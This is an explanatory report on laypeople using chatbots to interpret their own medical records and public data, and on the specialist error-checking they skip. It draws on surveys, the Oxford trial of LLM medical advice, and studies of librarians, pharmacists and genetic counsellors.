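# Chat interfaces to expert data and the loss of specialist error-checking

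## How laypeople came to query specialist data directly

A chat interface lets people ask a language model, an AI system that produces text, about a body of data, such as their own medical records, a government's economic statistics or a set of climate projections. Laypeople, meaning people without training in the relevant field, used to get such data through a specialist, such as a doctor, statistician, librarian or climate adviser. They now ask ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar products, and often act on the answer before any specialist has looked at it. This is faster, and sometimes gets them an answer where they would have had none, but they lose someone who might have noticed that the question left out the important part or that the number measured something other than what they asked about.

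*Should I Talk to ChatGPT Like It's My Doctor?* (Weinstock, 2026) describes one such exchange first-hand. Weinstock, a wellness columnist, had taken a broad blood test and opened the results on a weekend, when her doctor was offline. Her ferritin, the protein that stores iron, was 203.73 micrograms per litre, above the normal limit of 150. Her vitamin B12 was more than double the normal level. She asked ChatGPT why both were so high and whether something was terribly wrong, but told it nothing else about her health. The reply listed liver disease, chronic inflammation, blood disorders, heavy drinking and, less commonly, some cancers.

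ChatGPT's first reply was defensible as a list of what the two readings can mean together, but it frightened Weinstock badly. If she had stopped there, she would have gone into the week thinking about cancer. ChatGPT asked for her age, her sex and whether she took supplements or injections only after several more messages, and she then remembered an intravenous vitamin infusion two weeks earlier. The conversation ended with the infusion as the probable cause of the B12 reading and mild inflammation as the likely explanation for the ferritin, which was only slightly raised. She found the exchange useful when she spoke to her doctor, though the column does not report whether the doctor agreed.

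### From question to action

Her weekend went through six steps. The same six occur when the data are unemployment rates or rainfall projections.

1. A person asks a question. Laypeople ask in everyday words and leave out what they do not know to be relevant, as Weinstock left out the infusion. A doctor takes a history first. A good librarian or statistician asks what the person wants the figure for, and quite often finds that they need a different one.

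2. Someone, or some piece of software, retrieves the data. Weinstock had her two values in front of her. In other cases the software has to find the right test date, region, year or version of a series. A statistician would know that a country may publish several unemployment rates, and which of them fits the question.

3. The retrieved figure needs an interpretation. Robert Gluck, a nursing professor at Hofstra University, told Jones and Shea (2026), in *As more patients access health records online, many come away confused, scared or misinformed*, that any test result has to be read within the patient's larger history. A climate adviser does the equivalent by explaining that a projection depends on an assumed path of emissions, and so is not a forecast.

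4. The interpretation turns into words. Here the specialist chose what to put first, how much weight to give an unlikely but serious possibility, and how to say that a figure was uncertain.

5. The reader judges the answer. In a consultation a patient can see the doctor hesitate, and the doctor can see that the patient has misunderstood. At a screen the reader judges alone. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, point out that people looking for health information may lack the knowledge to verify what a model tells them, so that the decision really left to them is whether to bring the question to a chatbot at all.

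6. The person acts, or decides that no action is needed. They book an appointment, stop taking a tablet, or buy the house near the river. A specialist could still step in at this point by repeating the test, refusing the prescription or telephoning the patient who had not come back.

Good work in later steps does not correct an earlier error. If the software retrieves the wrong year's figure, interpreting it carefully and explaining it clearly will only make it more convincing. Much of the difficulty comes from silent errors, which are wrong answers that look right and come without an error message.

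### How a chat interface produces an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Catherine Shuster Bruce, a doctor and editor at the medical publisher BMJ Group, explains in Weinstock's column that the model uses probabilities to predict the most likely next token. Training on a very large body of text sets the model's internal numbers so that its predictions resemble what people write. The material the model starts with differs from one answer to the next.

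If someone types "what does high ferritin mean?" without attaching anything, and the software does not run a search, the model answers from patterns it learned in training. Those patterns tend to be reliable for facts that thousands of texts repeat and much less reliable for anything rare, local or recent. If someone asks for last month's inflation rate this way, the reply may give an old figure or one that no statistical office ever published.

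The person can instead paste in a laboratory report or upload a photograph of it. The software around the model can also fetch web pages or stored records unprompted and add their text to the question. Either way, the model predicts an answer from both the question and the document, and the correct number is usually somewhere in its input. The model may still take the value from the neighbouring column, and it cannot read a page it was not given.

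In query translation, the model turns the question into a formal request in a language that a database accepts. Ordinary software runs the request, the database returns a stored value, and the model writes a sentence around it. StatGPT, a chat interface to official statistics, relies on this method. The value comes back exactly as the database holds it. The weak point is the translation, because if the model requests the wrong series, the user gets an exact figure for something they didn't ask about.

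In all of these routes, the model writes the reply by predicting words. The reply therefore reads just as fluently and confidently whether the model has the correct value, a wrong one or none at all. A person who half remembers a figure tends to slow down, round it off or go and check. A model can write "probably" or "it may be", but it predicts those words too, and they may not reflect whether the figure is right. A single reply can also mix the routes. The B12 value might come from the patient's record, the normal range from the model's memory and the advice from a web page, all in the same tone, so a reader can't tell from the style which part to check.

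### What opened the data

In the past, American patients often could not see sensitive results, such as laboratory values and scans, until a clinician had been able to review them, interpret them and follow up (Richwine, Steitz and Everson, 2026, *Patient-Reported Experiences With Viewing and Understanding Test Results in Patient Portals*). The 21st Century Cures Act, a federal law of 2016, changed this by prohibiting "information blocking". The law requires immediate electronic access only on request, according to *Patient-Friendly Test Results and Patient-Initiated Messaging Among Adult Outpatients*. But the Department of Health and Human Services indicated that a broad policy of delaying results would probably count as blocking, even if no clinician had seen them yet. Many organisations responded by sending all results to the patient portal (the website or app where patients read their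 records) as soon as they were available.

The prohibition took effect on 5 April 2021. According to Rennie (2026), in *What Should You Do If a Lab Result in Your Patient Portal Looks Critical?*, it first covered a limited list of data elements and then, from 6 October 2022, all the electronic health information in a patient's record. Richwine and colleagues calculated from a national survey with 6,045 usable responses that, by 2024, 58% of patients with recent test results had read them in a portal before hearing from a clinician. Only 28% recalled anyone offering them a choice about this.

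Of the patients who looked at their results first, 66% felt they understood the results, and what they meant for their care, well or very well. In the same survey, 89% said their clinicians usually or always explained things clearly. The questions are worded too differently for a strict comparison, and neither tested whether people actually understood. Still, about a third of these early readers reported only a fair or poor understanding of their results, and they could easily turn to a chatbot for an explanation.

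Few patients seem to want to go back to waiting for their results. The systematic review *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation* reports a national survey in which most US portal users preferred to get results immediately, even before their provider had reviewed them. But some patients wanted to hear serious results from a person first, as did people caring for children with cancer. Olivia Brignati, a 22-year-old who often gets her results online before she sees her doctor, told Jones and Shea that the doctor should speak first because her mind "always thinks the worst".

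Official statistics and climate data opened up without any comparable fight over delay. Public bodies put their databases online for free, including the World Bank in 2010 and the European Union's Copernicus programme, which launched its Climate Data Store in 2018. In practice, most people still could not use them, because the data came as coded series and large gridded files, and users had to know the name of what they were looking for. This difficulty unintentionally acted as a filter, and most people who got through had some training or had asked someone with training. A chat interface removes the filter because users can now get a figure by asking a question in ordinary language.

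The last step came on 7 January 2026, when OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* announced a separate space within ChatGPT where users could upload files or connect medical records and wellness apps, and then ask, for example, how their cholesterol was trending. OpenAI released it to a small group of early users and offered record connections only in the United States. The company said the product was meant to support medical care and was not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

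The wider release followed on 23 July, when OpenAI opened the feature to logged-in adults in the United States on free and paid plans (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). More than 70% of the early users' health conversations had taken place outside the dedicated space, so OpenAI also let ChatGPT draw on connected records in any conversation, with the user's permission. People can still ask health questions without connecting any records. OpenAI reported that physicians had tested the feature extensively before release. It warned that connected information may be incomplete or out of date, for example when a medicine stays on the list after the patient has stopped taking it, and advised users to check important details against the original source. A doctor going through a medication list with a patient checks it by asking, but patients using ChatGPT have to check it themselves, which requires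 knowing that the list might be wrong.

### How many people ask

OpenAI reported that more than 230 million of its users worldwide asked health and wellness questions each week in January, based on its analysis of conversations with identifying details removed. By July, its figure was more than 300 million. This broad category includes questions about diet and exercise as well as blood tests.

Surveys give a narrower picture, covering the United States. The main ones are two polls by the health-policy organisation KFF (2026), one in February and March and one in May; Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*; and Gallup polling reported by Raynes and Maese in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*.

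| Survey | Sample | What it counted | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, October–December 2025 | more than 5,500 | have used AI for health information or advice | 25% |
| KFF, February–March 2026 | 1,343 | used AI for physical or mental health information in the past year | 32% |
| | | used it to explain tests, laboratory results or diagnoses | 19% |
| | | have entered personal medical information into an AI tool | 13% |
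| KFF, May 2026 | 2,480 | use AI for health information at least monthly | 29% (17% in June 2024) |
| Pew, June 2026 | 3,488 | use chatbots to find the cause of symptoms | 25% |
| | | use chatbots to help understand laboratory results | 20% |

The headline shares vary because some survey questions cover use "in the past year" and others cover use "at least monthly." On Weinstock's kind of question, asking a chatbot to explain test results, KFF and Pew have similar findings despite separate samples and different wording. KFF found that 19% of American adults had done this, and Pew found 20%. Among people who use chatbots, the share is 39%, according to the question-by-question results from Pew Research Center (2026).

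So far, chatbots have mostly supplemented older sources. In KFF's first poll, 80% of adults had sought health information from a professional in the past year and 68% from a search engine. YouGov found that even among Millennials, the generation most inclined to start with AI, only 11% named it as their first source of health information. All of these figures concern health, and there is no comparable count of people who ask chatbots about rents, school results or flood risk.

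### The case for asking directly

The people who gain most are those who never had access to a specialist. Among KFF's AI health users, 19% named the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason for asking a chatbot, and 18% said they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. The second figure rises to 38% among users under 30. Among Gallup's recent users, 32% of those in households earning less than $24,000 a year had used AI because they could not pay for a visit, compared with 2% of those in households earning $180,000 or more. In the same survey, 21% had turned to AI after a provider made them feel dismissed or ignored.

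Others have a doctor and use the chatbot to get more out of the appointment. Scientific American's *A third of Americans say they’ve asked AI to decode their medical results* reports that Judith Miller, aged 77, asked Claude about a medical imaging result before a follow-up visit and said the answers helped her take a fuller part in the decisions. Gallup found that 46% of users felt more confident in talking to a provider. In KFF's poll, 92% were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers on physical health, though only 19% were very satisfied. Satisfaction is weak evidence of accuracy, however, because users who don't notice an error can be as satisfied as those who get a correct answer.

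Laura Adams, a senior adviser to the National Academy of Medicine, argues in the same Scientific American article that chatbots should be compared with the care people can actually get, which may be none, and that a chatbot is "better than nothing". Her argument is hard to rebut for a person with no doctor and no money, provided that the chatbot does not talk them out of care they would otherwise have found. It is weaker for the larger group who can get care. In KFF's poll, the most common major reason users gave was wanting an answer quickly (65%), and 28% had received results before they could discuss them with a provider. Many of these people would have had a specialist's reading within days. For them, the value of a faster answer depends on what the doctor would have caught. It also depends on whether they still see the doctor, and 14% of Gallup's recent users said that AI advice had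 led them to skip a visit.

The argument for access is even stronger for statistics and climate data, because hardly anyone ever had a statistician to call. A tenant wondering about flood risk used to rely on a newspaper, a search engine or a guess. Specialists still reached that tenant indirectly, through footnotes to tables, warnings in press releases and journalists who called the statistical office before printing a number, but a chatbot can give a figure from a table without its footnote.

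## What specialists caught, and how often they are now skipped

Adding the footnote was only one of the checks a specialist made. Suppose a café owner asks a statistician for her town's unemployment rate. He asks why she wants it and learns that she is worried about finding a cook, so he chooses data on jobseekers within commuting distance, including those outside the town. If the database returns 31% for a prosperous district, he notices that the figure is implausible and looks for the mistake. He adds the caveat that matters to her, perhaps that the figure for such a small area rests on a few dozen survey answers, and leaves out the others. If he has no usable figure, he refuses to give one and refers her to a recruitment agency.

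### The reference interview

Librarians use the term "reference interview" for the conversation in which they find out what a person needs. The clearest description of it is in Robert Taylor's 1968 paper *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, which drew on taped interviews of 60 to 90 minutes with librarians and information specialists, many of whom served engineers and scientists.

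Taylor described four stages of a question. It starts as a "visceral" need, a vague dissatisfaction that the person may not be able to put into words. It becomes a conscious need, which the person could describe in a rambling way to a colleague, and then a formalised need, a clear statement of what they want to know. Finally, the person recasts it as a "compromised" need to suit what they think the library can deliver. Most people start by asking the compromised version. The librarian works back from it to the formalised need, and if possible to the conscious one, before starting to search.

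In one of Taylor's examples, a person asked for a copy of *Aviation Week* but was working on a broad company proposal about commercial aviation. Another wanted to verify that a place existed, and the request became a search for information on rat repellents. Both had guessed which document would hold the answer and asked for that. One librarian described an "eternal suspicion that what they ask is probably not what they really want".

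The interview covers five things: the subject, the purpose, the person's background, how the question fits the way the files are organised, and the kind of answer the person will accept. Taylor thought purpose was probably the most important, because people who cannot define what they want can usually explain why they want it. One librarian complained that a written question gives no feedback, and that only dialogue shows whether the two people mean the same thing.

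Taylor also separated questions from commands. A command assumes that the person knows exactly what they want and how the system is organised. A chat interface that turns someone's first message straight into a database request treats it as a command, even if it is phrased as a question. The software could ask a question of its own before searching. ChatGPT did ask Weinstock one, but only late in their exchange.

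Taylor had no figures for how often the interview led to a better answer, and said nobody else did either. The librarians he interviewed were describing their own work, and many knew their users personally. He acknowledged that public and academic libraries had fewer staff for this kind of help and that many people never asked for it. One interviewee described users who stood diffidently at the desk and apologised for interrupting.

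### Trained and untrained searchers

After working out what someone needs, a specialist has to find it, and a search can fail badly without anyone noticing. Blair and Maron (1985) tested this in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, using nearly 40,000 documents for a large corporate lawsuit, about 350,000 pages in total. The two principal defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals, who knew both the case and IBM's search program STAIRS, turned the requests into formal queries. The lawyers read the results and could ask for any number of further searches. Work on a request ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that the searches had found more than 75% of the relevant documents.

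Blair and Maron then sampled the documents the searches had missed, concentrating on parts of the collection likely to contain relevant ones. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing where they came from. Across the 40 requests used for the calculation, the searches had found an average of 20% of the relevant documents. The true share was probably lower, because the samples covered only part of the collection.

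The lawyers had some reason to be satisfied, since 79% of the documents they received were relevant, but they couldn't see the relevant documents that the searches had missed. When they wanted everything about an accident, the paralegals searched for "accident" and several proper names. But people involved had called it an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty", and the minutes of one meeting opened with a remark that everyone knew why they were there.

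The intermediaries did not catch this error. When the lawyers repeated five of the searches themselves, they found 15.2% of the relevant documents on average, against 10.7% for the paralegals, a difference that was not statistically significant. Current software can match documents by meaning as well as by exact wording, so the 20% can't be used to predict how a chatbot would do. But a person reading a chatbot's answer, like the lawyers, can judge what it contains and has little chance of noticing what it leaves out.

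Studies of medical databases show more benefit from training, though less than one might expect. DeMars and Perruso (2022), in *MeSH and text-word search strategies*, assembled 1,521 relevant items on the psychosocial side of type 1 diabetes in children and adolescents. A search in ordinary words found 54% of them, and a search using the database's own subject headings found 75%. Librarians learn these headings, but most other people don't know they exist. In *A comparison of patient, intervention, comparison, outcome (PICO)*, a randomised trial of two ways of framing a clinical question, 64 participants did their own searches. One group found an average of 17% of the relevant articles and the other 27%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

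*Evaluation of literature searching and article selection skills* compares colleagues on a team that prepared evidence summaries for clinicians. Two librarians together found 88% of the articles the team ended up using, while an expert in appraising studies, who was not a librarian, found 73%. Individually, the more experienced librarian found 75% and the junior one 60%, so the pair's advantage may owe as much to having a second searcher as to having a trained one. None of these studies tested laypeople with everyday questions, such as what a blood test means, which don't require such a thorough search.

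### Wrong tests and wrong prescriptions

The best counts of specialists catching errors come from laboratories and pharmacies, where a specialist reviews an order before anyone carries it out. In *Genetic Counselor Review of Genetic Test Orders in a Reference Laboratory*, Miller, Krautscheid and colleagues (2014) describe how seven genetic counsellors at ARUP Laboratories in the United States compared each complex test order with the patient's age, sex, family history and earlier results, and contacted the doctor or hospital if something did not fit. Over 21 months in 2010 and 2011, the counsellors changed about 26% of the orders. Of these changes, 61% corrected a wrong or wasteful order, which is roughly 16% of all orders reviewed.

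In one case, a doctor ordered gene sequencing for hereditary hemorrhagic telangiectasia, a blood vessel disorder, but wanted a test for hereditary hemochromatosis, in which the body stores too much iron. The names look alike on a form. Without the counsellor, the laboratory would have returned an accurate result for the wrong disease, and a negative result might have falsely reassured the doctor and patient. The counsellors also cancelled predictive tests for Huntington's disease, an incurable brain disorder, when nobody had documented the patient's informed consent.

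Other laboratories report very different rates. G2 Intelligence's *Laboratory Review of Genetic Test Orders Cuts Errors, Costs* (2016) describes a review of higher-risk orders in which the laboratory cancelled or modified only 3% because of an order error. Doctors without genetics training made such errors significantly more often than geneticists. Miller and colleagues, who all worked for ARUP at the time, probably found a higher rate partly because they also counted a test as misordered if a cheaper one would have answered the question. The counsellor in *The Importance of Genetics Experts in Optimizing Genetic Test Orders* (2020) would have changed or cancelled 82% of 44 orders, but these orders were not typical because all 44 were for tests that had gone unreimbursed.

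Pharmacists do similar work with prescriptions. In *Prevalence and Causes of Prescribing Errors* (Ryan, Ross and colleagues, 2014), ward pharmacists in Scottish hospitals recorded the errors they found during their normal checks. They found 3,364 errors among 44,726 prescribed medicines, or 7.5%, and 36% of patients' charts had at least one. One patient's chart listed 16 medicines meant for somebody else. The most common error, 29% of the total, was leaving out a medicine. To spot an omission, a pharmacist usually has to check an older record or ask the patient what they were taking at home.

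These checks sometimes stop serious mistakes. In *Prescribing errors in electronic prescriptions for outpatients intercepted by pharmacists*, pharmacists at a Chinese women and children's hospital stopped more than 500 errors in three months, including 76 severe enough that they might have caused harm. But the number of errors intercepted is a poor guide to how many people were spared an injury. A review of patient records in *Medication errors with electronic prescribing (eP)* found 85 prescribing and administration errors, three of which had resulted in harm. Miller and colleagues measured savings of about $48,000 a month in laboratory charges but did not follow the patients.

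The count also depends on how closely the specialist checks. In *The impact of pharmacist oriented mode on risk control*, pharmacists rechecked prescriptions that review software had already approved, about 40,000 under each of two working arrangements. They judged 0.24% improper under one and 1% under the other. According to *Pharmacists’ Interventions on Electronic Prescriptions from Various Specialty Wards*, published rates of pharmacist intervention range from under 1% to 45%, partly because hospitals classify errors differently and partly because some interventions only deal with a shortage or a change of brand. Errors that the pharmacist misses are not counted, a limitation stated in *Prescribing Errors and Pharmacist Interventions in Paediatric Primary Health Care* about its own figures.

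The larger gap in applying these studies to chat interfaces is that the counsellors and pharmacists were checking the work of health professionals. If trained doctors order the wrong test or omit a medicine this often, laypeople asking about their own records probably make more mistakes, but none of these studies measured laypeople's mistakes.

### Specialists' own mistakes and limits

In the Scottish hospitals, consultants made errors in 6.3% of the medicines they prescribed, only slightly lower than the 7.4% for doctors in their first year after qualifying. The pharmacists who check prescriptions also miss problems. In the Sri Lankan hospitals covered by *Nature of dispensing errors in selected hospitals providing free healthcare*, they overlooked 18 clinically significant drug interactions. But *The incidence and severity of errors in pharmacist-written discharge medication orders* found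 mistakes in only 0.2% of the 4,258 discharge orders that pharmacists at a London hospital wrote themselves.

A specialist's error can go just as unnoticed as a chatbot's. Williams and Tucker (2012), in *Case study*, describe a woman with a 50% chance of having inherited a harmful BRCA2 mutation, which greatly raises the risk of breast cancer. Her predictive test was negative, but she later developed breast cancer, and the sample tested positive when the laboratory retested it. Her family also carried a second, probably harmless variant. To avoid copying errors, the clinic had not stated on the request form which variant to look for.

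Specialists also disagree with one another. For one of the reviews in *Sensitivity and Precision of Search Strategies*, two librarians using the same word-frequency tool found 84% and 39% of the relevant records. Their results did not differ significantly across all the reviews, however. Blair and Maron cite experiments in which trained indexers assigned different subject terms to the same document, and in which one indexer chose different terms on a second attempt.

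The most serious limit is the shortage of specialists. Miller and colleagues put the number of practising clinical geneticists in the United States at 1,100 in 2007, and cite a study in which 54% of academic family doctors did not feel knowledgeable about the available genetic tests. Each counsellor at ARUP could handle three or four orders an hour. Many patients therefore depended on a family doctor who was unsure which test to order, and a counsellor reviewed the order only if the sample reached a laboratory that employed one.

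Specialists don't always provide the caveat either. One of Taylor's interviewees admitted to giving chemists and engineers lists of conflicting measurements without saying which ones to trust, because the library lacked the staff to evaluate them. He estimated that 1% of the recipients worked it out themselves. The others took the first number, averaged all of them or picked the one closest to their own. In medicine, Pew Research Center found that 22% of American adults use chatbots to learn more about a diagnosis from a doctor. Many patients evidently leave the appointment with questions, though this doesn't prove that the doctors explained badly.

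### Who still sees a professional

Surveys give some idea of how often people now skip the specialist's check on health questions. In KFF's poll of February and March 2026, 58% of those who had asked AI about their physical health said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider, so about four in ten did not. Follow-up was rarer for mental health, at 42%. Among all American adults under 30, 21% had asked AI about their physical health and not followed up, about twice the share among older adults.

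Many of those people, such as someone asking how much protein is in lentils, did not need a doctor and so lost no specialist check. Gallup's question, which produced the figure of 14% who had skipped a visit, is more useful because it asked recent users whether AI advice had kept them from seeing a provider "you otherwise would have seen" (West Health-Gallup, *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*). The answers still rely on people's guesses about what they would have done, and they don't show whether the visit would have changed anything. The percentage is safer to use than Raynes and Maese's projection of 14 million adults, which implies 100 million users in a single month, far more than the quarter of adults who said in the same survey that they had ever used AI for health information.

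The reasons are less clear, because KFF asked people why they had used AI but not why they stayed away from a doctor afterwards. Money is part of it. HealthDay (2026) reports that 27% of Gallup's recent users had turned to AI because they did not want to pay for a visit, in addition to the 14% who could not afford one. Time is another reason. Wilson, an assistant principal who sometimes works 70 hours a week, told PBS that she doesn't necessarily have time to see a doctor about something she feels is minor. Strong trust in AI seems to play a smaller part, since only 4% of Gallup's recent users strongly trusted the accuracy of its health information. Many of those who skipped a visit must therefore have acted on advice they only partly believed.

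Some people ask the chatbot whether they need a doctor. KFF found that 16% of adults had used AI this way for physical health in the past year, and Pew found that 15% ever do. The answer then replaces a specialist's referral, and if it is wrongly reassuring, nobody with training may hear about the problem until it gets worse. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) describes two lawsuits against OpenAI over alleged failures of this general kind. A Florida man who had a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from getting treatment. The family of a Seattle woman with epilepsy who died after tapering off her medication alleges that ChatGPT gave her dangerous and inaccurate advice.

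People also skipped checking with a doctor before chatbots existed. In KFF's May 2026 poll, only 36% of people who used social media for health information said they checked it with a doctor every time or most of the time. The question differs from the one about AI, so the two figures do not show which habit is riskier. The polls also cannot show how many checks chatbots have removed, because they do not measure what the same people would have done without them.

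More people use AI to prepare for a doctor's visit than to replace one. Of the recent users Gallup surveyed, 59% had researched a problem with AI before seeing a doctor and 56% had done so afterwards. These people still see a doctor, and those who arrive knowing which medicines and symptoms to mention may make the doctor's first check easier. But correcting a wrong answer takes time. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, told Scientific American that he sometimes has to spend the first 10 minutes of a 15-minute appointment talking the patient out of what ChatGPT had advised.

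An appointment doesn't help either if the patient trusts the chatbot's answer more than the doctor's. Scientific American also reports that a 75-year-old Seattle man died of a treatable form of leukaemia. He had reportedly refused treatment because AI-generated material wrongly suggested that he had a rare complication.

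## What laypeople leave out of their questions

A doctor who hears "I've got a terrible headache" asks how quickly it came on, because a severe headache that starts within seconds can mean bleeding around the brain. Someone who types the same words into a chat window has to know, without being asked, that the speed matters. Weinstock did not know that her vitamin infusion mattered until ChatGPT asked about it. The best measurement of the effect of such omissions comes from an Oxford-led randomised trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026).

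### The Oxford trial

Three doctors wrote ten everyday medical scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly develops a severe headache at the cinema. The five possible answers were self-care at home, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain each case. The scenarios also included irrelevant details, such as what the student was studying, so participants had to pick out the relevant ones.

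Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK each worked through one or two scenarios as if they were the patient. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which can also search the web) or to a control group that could use any source they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Participants chose a level of care and named all the conditions they considered relevant. The researchers counted the answer about conditions as correct if it included at least one from the doctors' list. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

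Given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group did better, at 47% according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*. The trial does not show why. It may be because a web page about an illness lists its symptoms, which readers can compare with their own, but nobody tested this.

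The differences were smaller for the level of care. Given the full case, the models alone chose correctly 56.3% of the time, compared with 43.0% for the participants, so better questions would have improved this decision only to a limited extent. No chatbot group differed significantly from the control group, and all four groups tended to judge the cases less urgent than they were. Using a chatbot therefore made people worse at naming what might be wrong, but not measurably worse at deciding where to seek care.

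### Where the right answers got lost

Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for the conditions the models had mentioned, so the loss can be divided into two steps. With the full case, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. In conversation with participants, GPT-4o did so in 65.7% of cases, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%. About a third of the participants' final answers named one. The share therefore fell by 18 to 32 percentage points in the first step, depending on the model, and by more than 30 in the second.

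These steps are approximate. Participants could name a condition the model had never mentioned, so they must have dropped somewhat more of the models' correct suggestions than the subtraction implies. The first step also mixes two causes, because the researchers asked directly for the relevant conditions when they tested the models alone, whereas a participant might have asked only whether to take a painkiller.

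The researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario, to see what was going wrong. In 16 of them, the first message gave only part of the information needed. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. In seven of these 16, the participant mentioned further symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. In the other nine, the missing symptoms never came up. Nine in 30 is close to the size of the first loss, but 30 conversations are too few to give the match much weight.

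Some participants also asked closed questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress, which narrowed what the model discussed. A doctor might answer that question and then ask about something else. The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, they started with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones as the participant supplied more detail. In two others, they gave too much weight to a single term that had little to do with the case, such as "Saudi Arabia".

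The most alarming pair of conversations involved the student with the headache, whose scenario described a subarachnoid haemorrhage (a bleed on the surface of the brain). Two participants sent GPT-4o very similar messages about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had said that the headache came on suddenly, the detail a doctor would have asked about first, though Bean and colleagues present the difference in advice as inconsistency. The first message still described enough to worry a doctor, so the advice to lie down was a bad error, which GPT-4o might have avoided by asking how the headache started.

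The second loss happened after the model had given a useful answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions.

A few participants used the models well. One, working on a kidney stone scenario, steered Llama 3 away from a misreading of the symptoms and reached the right conclusion. Another held back a detail and later used it to test the model's suggestions. This is quite a good way to check an answer, but only for someone who already knows which detail would distinguish one illness from another.

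### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

Developers often test medical knowledge with questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions from MedQA, a widely used set, about the conditions in their scenarios. The models generally scored above the 60% pass mark, and in several cases they scored above 80% while the people using them succeeded less than 20% of the time. An exam question describes the patient's age, history and symptoms in a paragraph. Its writer knows the answer and has already decided which details are relevant, a step that participants found hard.

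Simulated patients were a poor substitute for people. The researchers gave GPT-4o each scenario, told it to act as a patient without medical knowledge, and had it consult the same three models in 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did. They also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. Their success at naming conditions in a given scenario was unrelated to how well people did in it.

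Part of the reason may be that simulated patients are too cooperative. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compares patients played by language models with patients played by people in practice consultations about respiratory problems. Most of the models' replies followed the clinician's words more closely than people's replies did. Real users go off on tangents or ignore the question, and a developer who tests a chatbot only on attentive simulated patients will not find out how it responds when they do.

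Participants in the Oxford trial were also acting. They had a written case in front of them, were paid £2.25 and had nothing at stake. Someone in pain might describe it more carefully, or might be too frightened to. Real patients can also answer follow-up questions that the written case did not anticipate. Each participant used the chatbot for two cases at most, so the trial could not show whether regular users learn what to include. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of people making decisions with an algorithm's help and found that only 51 dealt with how behaviour changes over repeated use.

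### Have newer models closed the gap?

GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ are now several generations old, and current models know more medicine. The Oxford researchers respond in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions used for triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care) suggest the same problems remain. They are partly right, but much of the newer evidence comes from tests in which researchers type in complete cases. In one such test, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies. These tests can reveal weaknesses in the model's judgement, but not what a layperson would have left out.

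According to Bionity's *ChatGPT advises going to the doctor too often for harmless complaints*, when researchers entered exactly the same text several times, GPT-5's advice was sometimes right and sometimes wrong in 42% of cases. Newer models had fewer cases that they never solved, but more in which the answer varied from run to run. Someone who asks only once has no way of knowing that another attempt might have produced a different answer. The two headache conversations may therefore have differed partly by chance, and a more complete question would not remove that variation.

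In one other trial with laypeople, reported in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues asked participants to decide how urgent a case was before and after getting help. With a language model, their accuracy hardly changed, from 54.8% to 54.2%. With a good symptom-assessment app, it rose from 53.2% to 64.5%. Such apps usually ask the user a series of questions, so the user does not have to decide what to mention. That could explain the difference, but so could the way the app presents its recommendation.

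The most recent evidence on how models respond to an incomplete first message is from *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, July 2026). The researchers wrote four short scripts in which a patient starts with something vague and slightly misspelled, and ran each script once on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one script, the patient has been vomiting and suspects food poisoning. The patient's diabetes, skipped insulin and strange breathing emerge only later. Together these suggest diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

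In 9 of the 12 combinations of script and model, the first reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. All three models gave the vomiting patient home care advice and a list of warning signs, but none asked about long-term illness or regular medicines. When a patient reported a sore calf, all three began with treatment for a strained muscle. That patient turned out to have a swollen leg after a long journey and might have had a blood clot. When a patient wrote "chest hurt", all three models instead started with emergency warnings and questions. An alarming word changed their replies, but a patient who has misjudged the problem may not use one.

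Once the patient revealed the skipped insulin or the swollen calf, every model recognised the danger and recommended more urgent care. The models had enough medical knowledge, as they largely did in the Oxford trial. This was a small demonstration with scripted patients, and the final advice was usually cautious, so it does not show that chatbots miss most emergencies. None of these newer studies repeats the Oxford comparison with a 2026 model and real users, so it is unclear how much of the gap remains. However, models were still answering before asking questions in July, the habit that produced much of the first loss.

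### Asking back

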